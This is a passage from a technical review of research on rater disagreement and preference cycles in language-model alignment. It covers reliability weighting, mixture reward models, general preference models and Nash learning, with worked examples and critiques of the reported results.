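Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 PRISM retests into categories that roughly match some of these explanations. They attributed 25 to raters having no real preference and 14 to preferences that raters constructed on the spot. Four looked like carelessness or confusion, and one looked like a real but unformed opinion. In one of the 14 cases, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A rater could value the answer's balance but dislike its evasiveness, so a change in how much each mattered would explain the two scores.

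The researchers inferred the causes of these score changes from the content being scored. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in the "no preference" category because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. They acknowledge that having no preference and having a very unstable one can produce the same behavior. The counts are therefore better evidence of what raters were scoring than of why their scores changed.

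Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how much repeats alone can reveal. Record a choice of the first response as +1 and of the second as −1, and let m be a rater's average answer to a given query. If μ is the average of m across raters and τ is its variance, then

P(two raters disagree) − P(one rater disagrees with herself) = τ/2

Two answers disagree with probability (1 − their average product)/2. The average product is μ² for two different raters. For one rater answering twice, it is the average of m², which equals μ² + τ. The probability of disagreement is therefore τ/2 higher for two different raters than for one rater answering twice.

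Suppose half the raters always prefer the frank comment and the other half always prefer the tactful one. Two randomly chosen raters disagree 50% of the time, no rater disagrees with herself, and τ is 1. If every rater instead draws a new criterion at each query, raters disagree with themselves as often as with each other, 50% of the time, and τ is zero. Answering at random also gives a τ of zero, so repeating queries can't distinguish raters who switch criteria at every query from noise.

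The interval between repeats also matters, because the formula assumes that each rater has a stable type, meaning that her tendencies don't change between her two answers. In the poem example, if a rater's weights last for an hour, repeats a few minutes apart would give a τ of 1, and repeats a week apart would give a τ of 0.

Saravanan and colleagues also propose a rule for handling disagreement. If many raters would rather not choose, the developer should ask more questions. Otherwise, the developer should personalize when τ is large and average out the disagreement when it is small. In simulations, a developer using only 512 single answers per query picked the right action barely more often than chance. Adding up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with a "no preference" option made the choice reliable. But the rule has no separate category for raters who switch weights at every query, so it would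 treat their disagreement as noise even though it reflects a real conflict between criteria.

### Treating disagreement as error

Many developers already treat all disagreement as error, and some try to work out which raters make the most. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every comparison has one true label, which can be a win for either response or a tie. Each rater j has a table of error rates:

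C_tk = the probability that rater j answers k when the true label is t

The method starts with estimates of the labels and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then estimates the labels again, giving more influence to raters with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. A rater's reliability is her average chance of giving the correct label. The method drops comparisons it labels as ties and gives the others more weight in training when reliable raters agree:

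weight = ½(tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1)

Here H is the entropy of the vote in bits, with each vote counted in proportion to the rater's reliability. λ controls how steeply the weight rises. With λ at 1, a unanimous vote has a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote among equally reliable raters has a weight of 0.51.

Huang and colleagues added this method, which they call RGPO, to three ways of training a language model directly on comparisons. Across two small models, two datasets and three benchmarks, adding RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores and lowered the other four by at most 1.1 points. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, but ten of those came from a single training method, SimPO, which had done badly on one of the datasets.

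The results for a more standard method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), show where the gains came from. These figures are win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MultiPref dataset, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters:

| Training | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident comparisons | 36.1% | 45.2% |
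| RGPO without reliability estimates | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from re-estimating the labels, which also removes more comparisons because it creates more ties. Under ordinary averaging, 12% of comparisons were ties in both MultiPref and the other dataset, HelpSteer2. Re-estimation raised that to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. As a result, DPO trained on 9,177 MultiPref comparisons and RGPO on 7,424. Just removing the comparisons raters felt least confident about produced about half of the gain on Arena-Hard, but little of the gain on AlpacaEval. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of answers as if it were one person. Any gains there therefore can't come from knowing which people are reliable.

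This approach is sensible if the disagreement comes from slips, but it can also treat a minority's criterion as carelessness and give the majority's answers more weight as a result. Suppose five raters judge every comparison without making any mistakes. Three always go by helpfulness and two by harmlessness, and the two criteria conflict in half of the comparisons. The helpfulness raters win every conflict 3–2, so the method uses their answers as the true labels. The harmlessness raters match those labels only half the time, so they get a reliability of 0.5, compared with 1 for the others. Weighting the votes by reliability then raises the agreement in a 3–2 vote from 60% to 75%, and its training weight from 0.51 to 0.59.

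If all five raters instead switch criteria from query to query, they end up with similar reliabilities. When the criteria conflict, the votes often split, and split votes get a low weight or are dropped as ties. The remaining training data consist largely of comparisons in which one response is better on both criteria. This loses the information about how much harmlessness people would give up for more help, which was in the discarded comparisons.

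Huang and colleagues say that their true label isn't meant to be a single objectively correct answer, and they used only ratings of helpfulness. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. A rater who always uses the same meaning would pass every consistency check, yet RGPO could still treat them as unreliable. The benchmarks wouldn't reveal this, because each reports one overall win rate.

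### Why pairs can't reveal the mixture

A developer who keeps the conflicting comparisons may still be unable to recover the different criteria behind them, because very different pools of raters can give exactly the same pairwise answers, as the tied rankings in the previous section showed. For example, a pool split evenly between the rankings ABC and CBA gives 50% on every pair, and so does a pool split evenly between BAC and CAB.

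If the developer asks each rater to pick the best of the three, the first pool divides its choices between A and C, and the second divides them between B and C.

Best-of-three choices, combined with pairwise ones, reveal the share of raters with each of the six rankings. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* uses the relevant identity:

P(A over B over C) = P(B over C) − P(B is best of the three)

This holds because anyone who ranks B above C either puts B first or puts A above both. The first pool gives 50% − 0% = 50% for the ranking ABC, and the second gives 50% − 50% = 0%. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) applies the idea to rewards that rise and fall together, as they do when a change of weights affects several responses. It proves that best-of-three choices are enough to recover the average rewards and their correlations, and that pairwise choices are not.

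The main result for types of raters comes from Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that a rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum β·ψ, where ψ lists known features of the response, such as relevance and style, and β contains the rater's own weights. The rater then chooses with logistic noise. If half the raters have weights β and the other half have −β, the share who choose response 1 over response 2 is

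½σ(β·(ψ_1 − ψ_2)) + ½σ(−β·(ψ_1 − ψ_2)) = ½

The two terms always add up to one half, because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). One answer from each rater therefore isn't enough to determine β, however many raters there are.

Having raters choose among three responses can distinguish disagreement from indifference when pairwise choices can't. Suppose three responses differ only in length, with scores of −1, 0 and 1. Half the raters put a weight of 2 on length and the other half put a weight of −2 on it. Every pairwise choice splits evenly, as it would if nobody cared about length. But only 12% of raters pick the medium response as the best of the three, compared with 33% if nobody cared.

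Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem by Fox and colleagues (2012) to show that three-way choices identify the whole distribution of weights under mild conditions. One choice from each rater is enough, and the raters needn't rank the two options they reject. But the theorem requires an unlimited number of raters and enough variety in the features of the responses. The argument also depends on the weighted-sum formula and the logistic noise.

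Without such a formula, three options may not be enough. Suppose half the raters in one pool rank four responses ABCD and half rank them BADC, while a second pool is split evenly between ABDC and BACD. Every choice from two, three or four responses has the same probabilities in both pools, because no choice depends on both the order of A and B and the order of C and D. Complete rankings of any three responses also have the same probabilities, so only a ranking of all four can distinguish the pools. *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022) proves that no algorithm can recover certain mixtures like this one from people's first choices, whichever sets of options it offers them.

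However, a learner can infer more from pairwise answers when it has each option's scores on the objectives. The flat hunter from the first section chooses Mill Lane over Park Street whenever her rent weight exceeds 3/8, so the share of times she chooses it is the probability that her weight is above 3/8. Other pairs of flats have other thresholds, and enough of them would determine the whole distribution of her weights. The counterexample with β and −β can't arise here, because trade-off weights are never negative. Dubey and colleagues could estimate their archetypes' weights from pairwise answers because their learner had every design's scores.

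The developer cannot tell who holds the different weights from known scores or a third option. If every rater picked ABC or CBA at random for each query, with both equally likely, their first choices would split evenly between A and C, just as they would if half the raters always held ABC and the other half always held CBA. To tell these two pools apart, the developer needs to know which answers came from the same person.

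### One reward function per rater

Chidambaram and colleagues assume that the camps are permanent. Their method, EM-DPO, starts with several copies of a language model, one for each type of rater, and alternates between two steps:

1. For each rater, estimate the probability that she belongs to each type by multiplying the chances that the type's model gives to all her choices.
2. Retrain each type's model on everyone's answers, weighted by the probability that the rater belongs to that type. Update the share of raters in each type.

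The developer can tune the number of types. A further procedure combines the models into one and tries to minimize the loss for the worst-off type.

The multiplication in step 1 works well when each rater's weights stay the same across comparisons. Suppose helpfulness raters pick the more helpful response in 90% of conflicts and harmlessness raters pick it in 10%. A helpfulness rater is then 9⁴, or about 6,600, times as likely as a harmlessness rater to pick it four times in a row.

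If raters draw a new criterion at each query, however, the same calculation assigns them to types on the basis of luck. A rater who picks the more helpful response in 12 conflicts out of 20 gets the same odds of 6,600 to 1, because her 8 opposite choices cancel 8 of the 12 and leave 4. Later rounds should correct some of this, since the raters assigned to the helpfulness type would pick the more helpful response only slightly more than half the time. With enough data the two models would converge, and the developer would have one model again.

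The three walking aids show the difference for separate reward functions. Suppose the clinic has a large pool of raters and the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are equally common. In one version each rater keeps her ranking, and in the other she draws a new one at every query. With unlimited answers, the results are:

| | Fixed rankings | New ranking at every query |
|---|---|---|
| Pool chooses A over B | 67% | 67% |
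| Two raters disagree about A and B | 44% | 44% |
| A rater disagrees with herself about A and B | 0% | 44% |
| Correct predictions, one utility for the pool | 50% | 50% |
| Correct predictions, one utility per rater | 100% | 50% |
| Correct predictions, the pool's majority on each pair | 67% | 67% |

Fitting a separate utility to each rater removes the cycle if each rater's ranking is fixed, because the cycle then exists only in the pooled answers. If the rankings change, each rater's own answers contain the same cycle, and her best-fitting utility predicts them no better than a coin toss.

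With little data, separate reward functions can seem more accurate than they are. If a rater who redraws her ranking answers each of the three queries once, her answers form a consistent ranking two thirds of the time. A utility fitted to that ranking would reproduce all three answers but correctly predict only 52% of her next ones. The developer would predict more of them correctly by using the pool's majority choice for each pair.

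Real raters may fall between these extremes. Suppose half of them judge by helpfulness 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A pooled model can't predict their choices in conflicts better than chance, while a separate model for each rater can be right 80% of the time. Two randomly chosen raters disagree about a conflict 50% of the time, and a rater who judges the same conflict twice disagrees with herself 32% of the time. The 18-point gap comes entirely from lasting differences between people, so a developer could measure it on a small set of repeated comparisons before training separate models.

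Even a little information about raters can be worth collecting. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single chatbot for everyone should maximize the average reward across types of users, which cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons. It finds that minimal information about the raters brings a substantial improvement, and that full feedback from every type is enough to learn the best single chatbot. If a rater's weights hold steady within a session but can change between sessions, the same reasoning favors recording the session along with the rater. A reward function for each session could then use the rater's early answers to predict her later ones. A single reward function for the rater would get those later answers wrong whenever her weights had changed since her last session.

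## Sushi, jokes and chatbot answers: testing real preference data for cycles

Giving each rater or session a separate reward function still assumes that every option has a score for that rater or session. A learner can instead predict the answer to each pair directly, without scores. Such models often predict real comparisons slightly better than a single utility. This doesn't show that the comparisons contain cycles, because a single utility also failed on X+, X and Y, which have a clear order. Few studies count cycles in real data, and most of those pool many people or many measurements.

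### A preference function for pairs

Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, replace the utility gap f(x) − f(x′) with a function g that takes both options at once:

P(x over x′) = σ(g(x, x′)), where g(x, x′) = −g(x′, x)

The condition on g makes the two choice probabilities for a pair sum to 1. The value of g is the log-odds of choosing x over x′. The log-odds of x over x′ and of x′ over x″ need not sum to the log-odds of x over x″, so g can represent a cycle.

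In their example of how a cycle might arise, a product description includes a detail that matters when the user compares C with A but not when she compares C with B. Because her criterion depends on the pair, this resembles the rule that Tversky's participants used more than it resembles random changes of weights.

To learn g from a few answers, Chau and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which needs a covariance between any two pairs. Let k(u, v) be the usual covariance between the utilities of options u and v. The covariance between the pairs (u, u′) and (v, v′) is then

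utility model: k(u,v) + k(u′,v′) − k(u,v′) − k(u′,v)

general model: k(u,v)k(u′,v′) − k(u,v′)k(u′,v)

The second formula comes from taking a random function h of two options, with covariance k(u,v)k(u′,v′), and setting g(u,u′) = (h(u,u′) − h(u′,u))/√2. Swapping u and u′ reverses the sign of g, as required. Chau and colleagues credit the formula to Pahikkala and colleagues (2010) and prove that, with a suitable k, it can approximate any bounded, continuous preference function that approaches zero for extreme options.

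Suppose options A, B and C are so unlike one another that k is 1 between an option and itself and 0 between different options. In the utility model, g(A,B), g(B,C) and g(C,A) each have variance 2, and any two of them have covariance −1. The variance of their sum is 3 × 2 − 6 × 1 = 0, so the cycle sum is always zero. In the general model, the three values are independent and their sum has variance 3. The prior probability of a cycle in this model is 1/4, because two of the eight equally likely patterns of winners are cycles.

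The drawback of this freedom is that learning that A beats B and B beats C no longer helps the model predict the choice between A and C. The model can generalize only between similar pairs. With the covariance from the room-temperature example, the values of g for 13 °C versus 19 °C and 13 °C versus 20 °C have a correlation of 0.88, so the model can still learn much about one pair from an answer about the other.

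Chau and colleagues found that the general model did better than the utility model on every real dataset they tried. They take this as evidence that violations of a single ranking are ubiquitous. But the general model should also do better whenever log-odds fail to add up, even without a cycle. Chau and colleagues also suggest that items may fall into groups, with a clear order within each group but no meaningful comparison between groups. For example, an online shop that infers preferences from search histories may compare products from different categories. A single utility would fit such data badly even if each shopper's weights never changed.

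Zoghi and colleagues (2015) provide more direct evidence. They compared ranking methods for search engines two at a time and, far more often than not, found no method that beat all the others. Unless some pairs tie, having no overall winner implies a cycle. But each method's record combines its results on many searches, so the cycle need not appear in any single search.

### Two ways for a reward model to fall short

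A reward model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, which its final layer turns into a score. Responses with the same embedding must get the same score, so the model can fail to fit preference data either because it doesn't distinguish two responses or because no set of scores would fit the data.

Dong and colleagues separate these failures exactly. Let p be the actual choice probability for a pair, p̃ the average of p over all the pairs that have the same two embeddings, and q the reward model's prediction. Writing KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the excess loss is

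average of KL(p, p̃) + average of KL(p̃, q)

The first term is the *embedding loss*, and the second is the *agreement cost*. The split is exact because p̃ and q each take the same value on all pairs that look alike, so the differences between p and p̃ cancel out in the second term.

In the clinic's 0.6 cycle, for example, if the embedding doesn't distinguish A from C, p̃ for A and C as a group against B is the average of 0.6 and 0.4, which is 0.5.

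| Embedding | Embedding loss (nats) | Agreement cost (nats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all three designs alike | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Treats A and C alike | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Distinguishes all three | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

With a coarse embedding, every comparison looks like a coin toss, which hides the cycle. A richer embedding reveals it and moves the loss from the first column to the second. Dong and colleagues prove more generally that a cycle with clear majorities remains visible unless the embedding loses a lot of information about the choice probabilities.

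They describe this as a tradeoff in which richer embeddings can make the overall fit worse, and report that the total loss is often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. But their theory assumes that a richer embedding keeps every distinction a coarser one makes. The final layer can then give the same scores as before without using the new dimensions, so the lowest achievable total loss can't rise. If the total loss rises in practice, something else must be the cause, such as an incomplete fit. A rise is less surprising in their DPO tests, where they average a fixed language model's scores within each group of similar responses instead of fitting new scores.

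The cycle sum gives a lower bound on the agreement cost. For three options whose pairs are equally common, with cycle sum C,

agreement cost ≥ κC²/18

where κ is the smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃) among the three pairs. Differences in utility add up to zero around the loop, so the errors in the three predicted log-odds must add up to C. Their average square is smallest when each error is C/3, which makes it at least C²/9. An error of t in the log-odds costs at least κt²/2 nats, and multiplying the two gives the bound. For the 0.6 cycle it comes to 0.0197, against an actual cost of 0.0201.

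The bound covers only reward models whose predictions are no more extreme than p̃. The best logistic fit to X+, X and Y violates this condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild, by predicting 68% for a pair whose actual probability is 50.5%.

### Jokes, sushi and chatbots

Dong and colleagues measured both terms on three real datasets. Jester contains ratings of jokes on a continuous scale, Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot conversations. They turned the ratings and rankings into pairwise choices and used two pretrained language models to embed the jokes, sushi types and responses. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. They plot these results as curves but don't report how many cycles the datasets contain.

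In Jester and Sushi, each person's pairwise choices come from one set of ratings or one ranking, so no individual can be inconsistent. Any cycle must come from pooling different people's choices, as with May's students. These datasets therefore can't show whether someone's weights change between queries.

A positive agreement cost doesn't show that the pool has a cycle either, since X+, X and Y have a positive cost without a cycle when the embedding distinguishes all three. We would also need to count majority cycles to say how often real pools produce them.

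Dong and colleagues also ask whether repeated training would produce a good embedding on its own. In their model, each round shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses, then refits the embedding and the reward model. They prove that neither the embedding error nor the chance of a cycle has to fall from round to round. The process can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same score, so that the reward model no longer ranks them. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss increased.

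### How likely are pooled cycles?

Dong and colleagues cite *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) as showing that the chance of a cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of raters grows. Adding raters alone doesn't generally make a cycle nearly certain. If three raters each rank three responses at random, the majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6%. With three responses and ever more raters, the chance rises only to 8.8%.

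Adding responses makes a cycle more likely. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate triples, and random rankings of separate triples are independent. In a large pool, the chance that none of the ten is a cycle is about 0.912¹⁰ = 40%, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 60%. With 90 responses it is at least 94%. The true chances are higher because these figures ignore the other triples.

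Real raters mostly agree that a correct answer is better than gibberish, and this agreement makes cycles less common than they would be if raters ranked at random. A cycle among several poor responses also does no harm if every rater prefers the same other response to all of them. When choosing what a chatbot should say, whether the top responses form a cycle matters more than whether any responses do.

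*Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows how easily a search over many triples finds a cycle. It treats three performance metrics, such as speed or brevity, as voters, and the candidates are language models tested on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. At least one cycle appeared in 51 of the subjects. But a subject counts if any choice of three metrics produces a cycle among any three models, so this figure doesn't measure how common cycles are among all the triples. The cycles also don't come from changing weights, since each metric always has one vote.

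Language models can also produce cycles when they act as the decision maker. A model that always picks the first option will produce a perfect cycle if asked to choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A, with the options in that order. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found fewer cycles in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models on its Quora questions. Excluding models with a strong position bias weakened this to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 after the same exclusion. The paper treats the unfiltered results as more representative, arguing that the cause of a cycle shouldn't matter. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because asking each question in both orders can cancel a position bias but not a conflict between criteria.

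Even without such a bias, pooling a language model's answers can make its preferences look cyclic. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes models whose repeated answers form cycles when added up, although the answers can come from a few internally consistent orderings. Its mixture model recovers the separate orderings. This is like the adviser's situation, with samples from a language model in place of days of the week. A mixture of orderings is an alternative to the pair function g, and is more restrictive because it must satisfy the triangle condition.

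### Scoring pairs of chatbot responses

A neural network can serve as g. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a *preference model* that takes a prompt with two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They argue that such a model depends far less than a reward model on which responses the raters compared. When a learner asked the clinic only about A against B and B against C, a single utility had to put A above C. A preference model can still favor C over A, although without any data on that pair its prediction could still be wrong.

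A network that reads two responses together may change its estimate when they swap places. Averaging the results for both orders fixes this, as Chau and colleagues note, but doubles the computation. The number of pairs is a bigger problem. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 readings, while a reward model needs only 100.

The General Preference Model, published in 2025, avoids this cost by giving each response a short vector and calculating the log-odds from the two vectors. In the simplest case, each vector is a point in a plane, at distance L from the center and at angle φ. The log-odds of response i over response j are

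L_i L_j sin(φ_j − φ_i)

Each response then beats every response less than 180° ahead of it. If A, B and C lie at 0°, 120° and 240°, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With L² = 0.47, each of these wins occurs 60% of the time.

A single plane can't also represent a fourth response that beats all three. They would have to lie within half a turn ahead of it, but they are spread around the whole circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point this out and add an ordinary score r to the vectors:

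log-odds of i over j = r_i − r_j + v_i · W v_j

The matrix W makes the last term change sign when the responses swap places, as the sine does. A response with a high enough score beats all the others, even if those others form a cycle.

Huang, Li and colleagues also claim that vectors of any fixed length fail for some cycles, but their proof doesn't establish this. They fix the vectors of the responses in the cycle and then show that no vector can represent a winner. With two planes, the same cycle can be placed in one and the winner in the other, as their earlier example shows.

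In their theory, r is the transitive part of the preferences and the vector term is the cyclic part. Each option's score is its average log-odds against all the options, itself included. The differences between these scores are the transitive part of the log-odds, and the remainder is the cyclic part. For three options, the cyclic part of each pair around the loop is C/3, one third of the cycle sum, so like the cycle sum it can be larger for options with a clear majority order than for a real cycle.

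### Do the gains come from cycles?

Huang, Li and colleagues trained these models on a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons, starting from two small language models. In the combined model, one network produces the score, the vector and a weight for the cyclic part that depends on the prompt. They tested the trained models on RewardBench 2, where most tasks require picking the best of four responses.

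| Preference model | Numbers per response | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single utility | 1 | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| Vectors only | 2 | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| Vectors only | 4 | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Utility and vectors | 3 | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Utility and vectors | 5 | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The best combined model beats the best alternative by 1.23 points on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama. This is weak evidence that human preferences contain cycles, because the task is to put one correct response above three others, and representing a cycle among them doesn't raise a model's score.

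The benchmark also has a section called Ties, in which several answers are equally good. Huang, Li and colleagues emphasize their lead there, but the published scores are all multiples of 1/102, so the section seems to be scored on 102 items. If so, the combined model beat the best alternative by one item on each language model.

Small design choices made about as much difference as the cyclic part. On Gemma, replacing the prompt-dependent weight with a fixed one lowered the three-number model's score by 1.14 points, erasing almost the whole gain. On Llama, dropping the requirement that vectors have length 1 raised the five-number model's score by 0.58 points to 71.25%, the highest of any version.

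Huang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the "cyclic" vectors may also capture some of the ordinary ranking. The vector term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. Otherwise, responses that do well against the average vector gain an advantage over most rivals. When they checked the three-number model on Gemma, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), with a length of 0.53, more than half that of a single vector.

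They then used the preference models to train chatbots, changing the weights on the score and the cyclic part over time. In round t, the score is multiplied by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The first round therefore doubles the score and ignores the cyclic part, which reaches only 42% of its full strength by the third round. With the Gemma preference model, this method raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval by 1.75 points over training with both parts at full strength throughout. On Arena-Hard, it reached 46.8%, against 40.9% for a single utility with the standard method. Modeling cycles probably didn't produce these gains, since giving the cyclic part less weight increased them.

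The clearest demonstration uses artificial cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues took responses rated on several criteria and chose triples in which A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third. They added a fourth response that beats the others on all three. The combined model learned both the winner and the cycle, while two-number vectors failed, as expected from the geometry. But in these data, each pair has a fixed criterion and a fixed answer. Someone who drew new weights at every query could not produce such a cycle, because the three majorities in a cycle caused by switching weights can't all exceed two thirds.

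### A policy that no rival beats

A preference model estimates who wins each comparison, but it doesn't choose an answer. If one response beats all the others, a developer can train the chatbot to give it. In a cycle there is no such response, and Munos and colleagues propose a mixture instead. A *policy* is a rule that gives each response a probability, and P(π over π′) is the average chance that a response from policy π is preferred to one from policy π′. Their method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, looks for the policy with the best worst case:

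choose π to maximize the smallest value of P(π over π′) across all rivals π′

We can treat the comparison as a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching policies. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* notes that any policy wins exactly half the time against itself. No policy can therefore guarantee a win rate above 50%, but the minimax theorem shows that some policy does guarantee 50%. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the older names for such a policy, the von Neumann winner and the maximal lottery.

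In the 0.6 cycle, suppose the policy picks A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its chances of being preferred to each design are

against A: 0.5 + 0.1(c − b)

against B: 0.5 + 0.1(a − c)

against C: 0.5 + 0.1(b − a)

For none of these to fall below 0.5, c must be at least b, a at least c, and b at least a, so all three must be equal. The policy then picks each design a third of the time and wins half the time against every rival. A policy that always picks A would lose to C 60% of the time.

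The solution is less intuitive when the margins differ. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 55%. The equilibrium policy then picks A 57% of the time, B 14% and C 29%. A's share depends on how strongly B beats C, because C is the only option that beats A. If every pair appears equally often in the data, a logistic utility ranks B first because B has the highest average chance of winning, even though the equilibrium policy picks B least often.

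To train a chatbot this way, Munos and colleagues have the current model and an opponent each write a response, and use the preference model's estimate as the reward. The opponent blends the current model with the starting model, which keeps it from changing too fast. The researchers prove that, in a simplified setting where each response has its own adjustable probability, the latest version of the model approaches an equilibrium of a game that penalizes drifting from the starting model.

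With that penalty, the practical difference from RLHF can be small. In the 0.6 cycle, the fitted reward model gives all three designs the same score, so RLHF leaves the starting model's proportions unchanged. If the starting model already produced each design a third of the time, RLHF and Nash learning would agree. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) proves more generally that the two methods stay close when the part of the preferences that no utility can represent is small. In a natural version of Nash learning, the first step approximately reproduces the RLHF solution, and the correction for the part that no utility can represent appears in the second step.

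### A lottery for whom?

Munos and colleagues defend the mixture as fairer to a divided population. In their example, three types of people each favor a different response, and together their preferences form a cycle with two-thirds majorities. If one type becomes slightly rarer than the others, RLHF without a penalty always gives the same response, while the equilibrium still gives each response about a third of the time. However, one type is indifferent between responses 1 and 3 and between 2 and 3 but always prefers 2 to 1, so no utility fits that type's preferences. The argument works just as well if a third of the people hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB.

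Nash learning doesn't mix responses unless the preferences contain a cycle. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two responses, one preferred by slightly more than half the population. Nash learning, like RLHF, gives that response every time, and switches completely if the majority tips the other way. A population split 51–49 therefore gets no mixture, although it is almost evenly divided.

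Kim and colleagues want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise answers only limit what these shares can be. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to C, so in the 0.6 cycle at most 40% of people can rank A first. The same limit applies to B and C, and the shares add up to 100%, so each must lie between 20% and 40%. Kim and colleagues base their policy on the shares that the answers allow. When two responses are nearly tied, the policy gives each substantial probability.

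The case for a lottery is weaker for one person who is still exploring a trade-off. The clinic has to buy one walking aid, and nobody will pit its choice against the design that beats it most often. Koriyama and Liang object on similar grounds that the worst-case objective is pessimistic and may not suit chatbot training. They suggest a sequence of improvements, in which each new response is drawn at random, with more weight on those that people prefer to the current one. Applied to the 0.6 cycle, their basic rule moves from A to C with probability 47%, stays at A with probability 32% and moves to B with probability 21%. It keeps circling through the designs and, in the long run, also spends a third of its time at each, which describes an undecided person fairly well but doesn't help her choose.

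When a person's weights keep changing, letting her choose each time is better than drawing lots if the product has adjustable settings, as a chatbot or self-driving car might. A lottery could be seen as fair to her future selves, since each would get its favorite some of the time, but it ignores what she wants when she uses the product, which she can often say. Suppose the clinic's weights are uniform and it uses weighted sums. Each design then has an average total of 2.0, and so does any lottery over the three. If the wearer could pick the best design under her current weights each time, the average would be 2.44. When only one design can be kept, a lottery does no better on average than picking any of the three, and she can't tell from the comparisons alone which weights she will have when she uses it.
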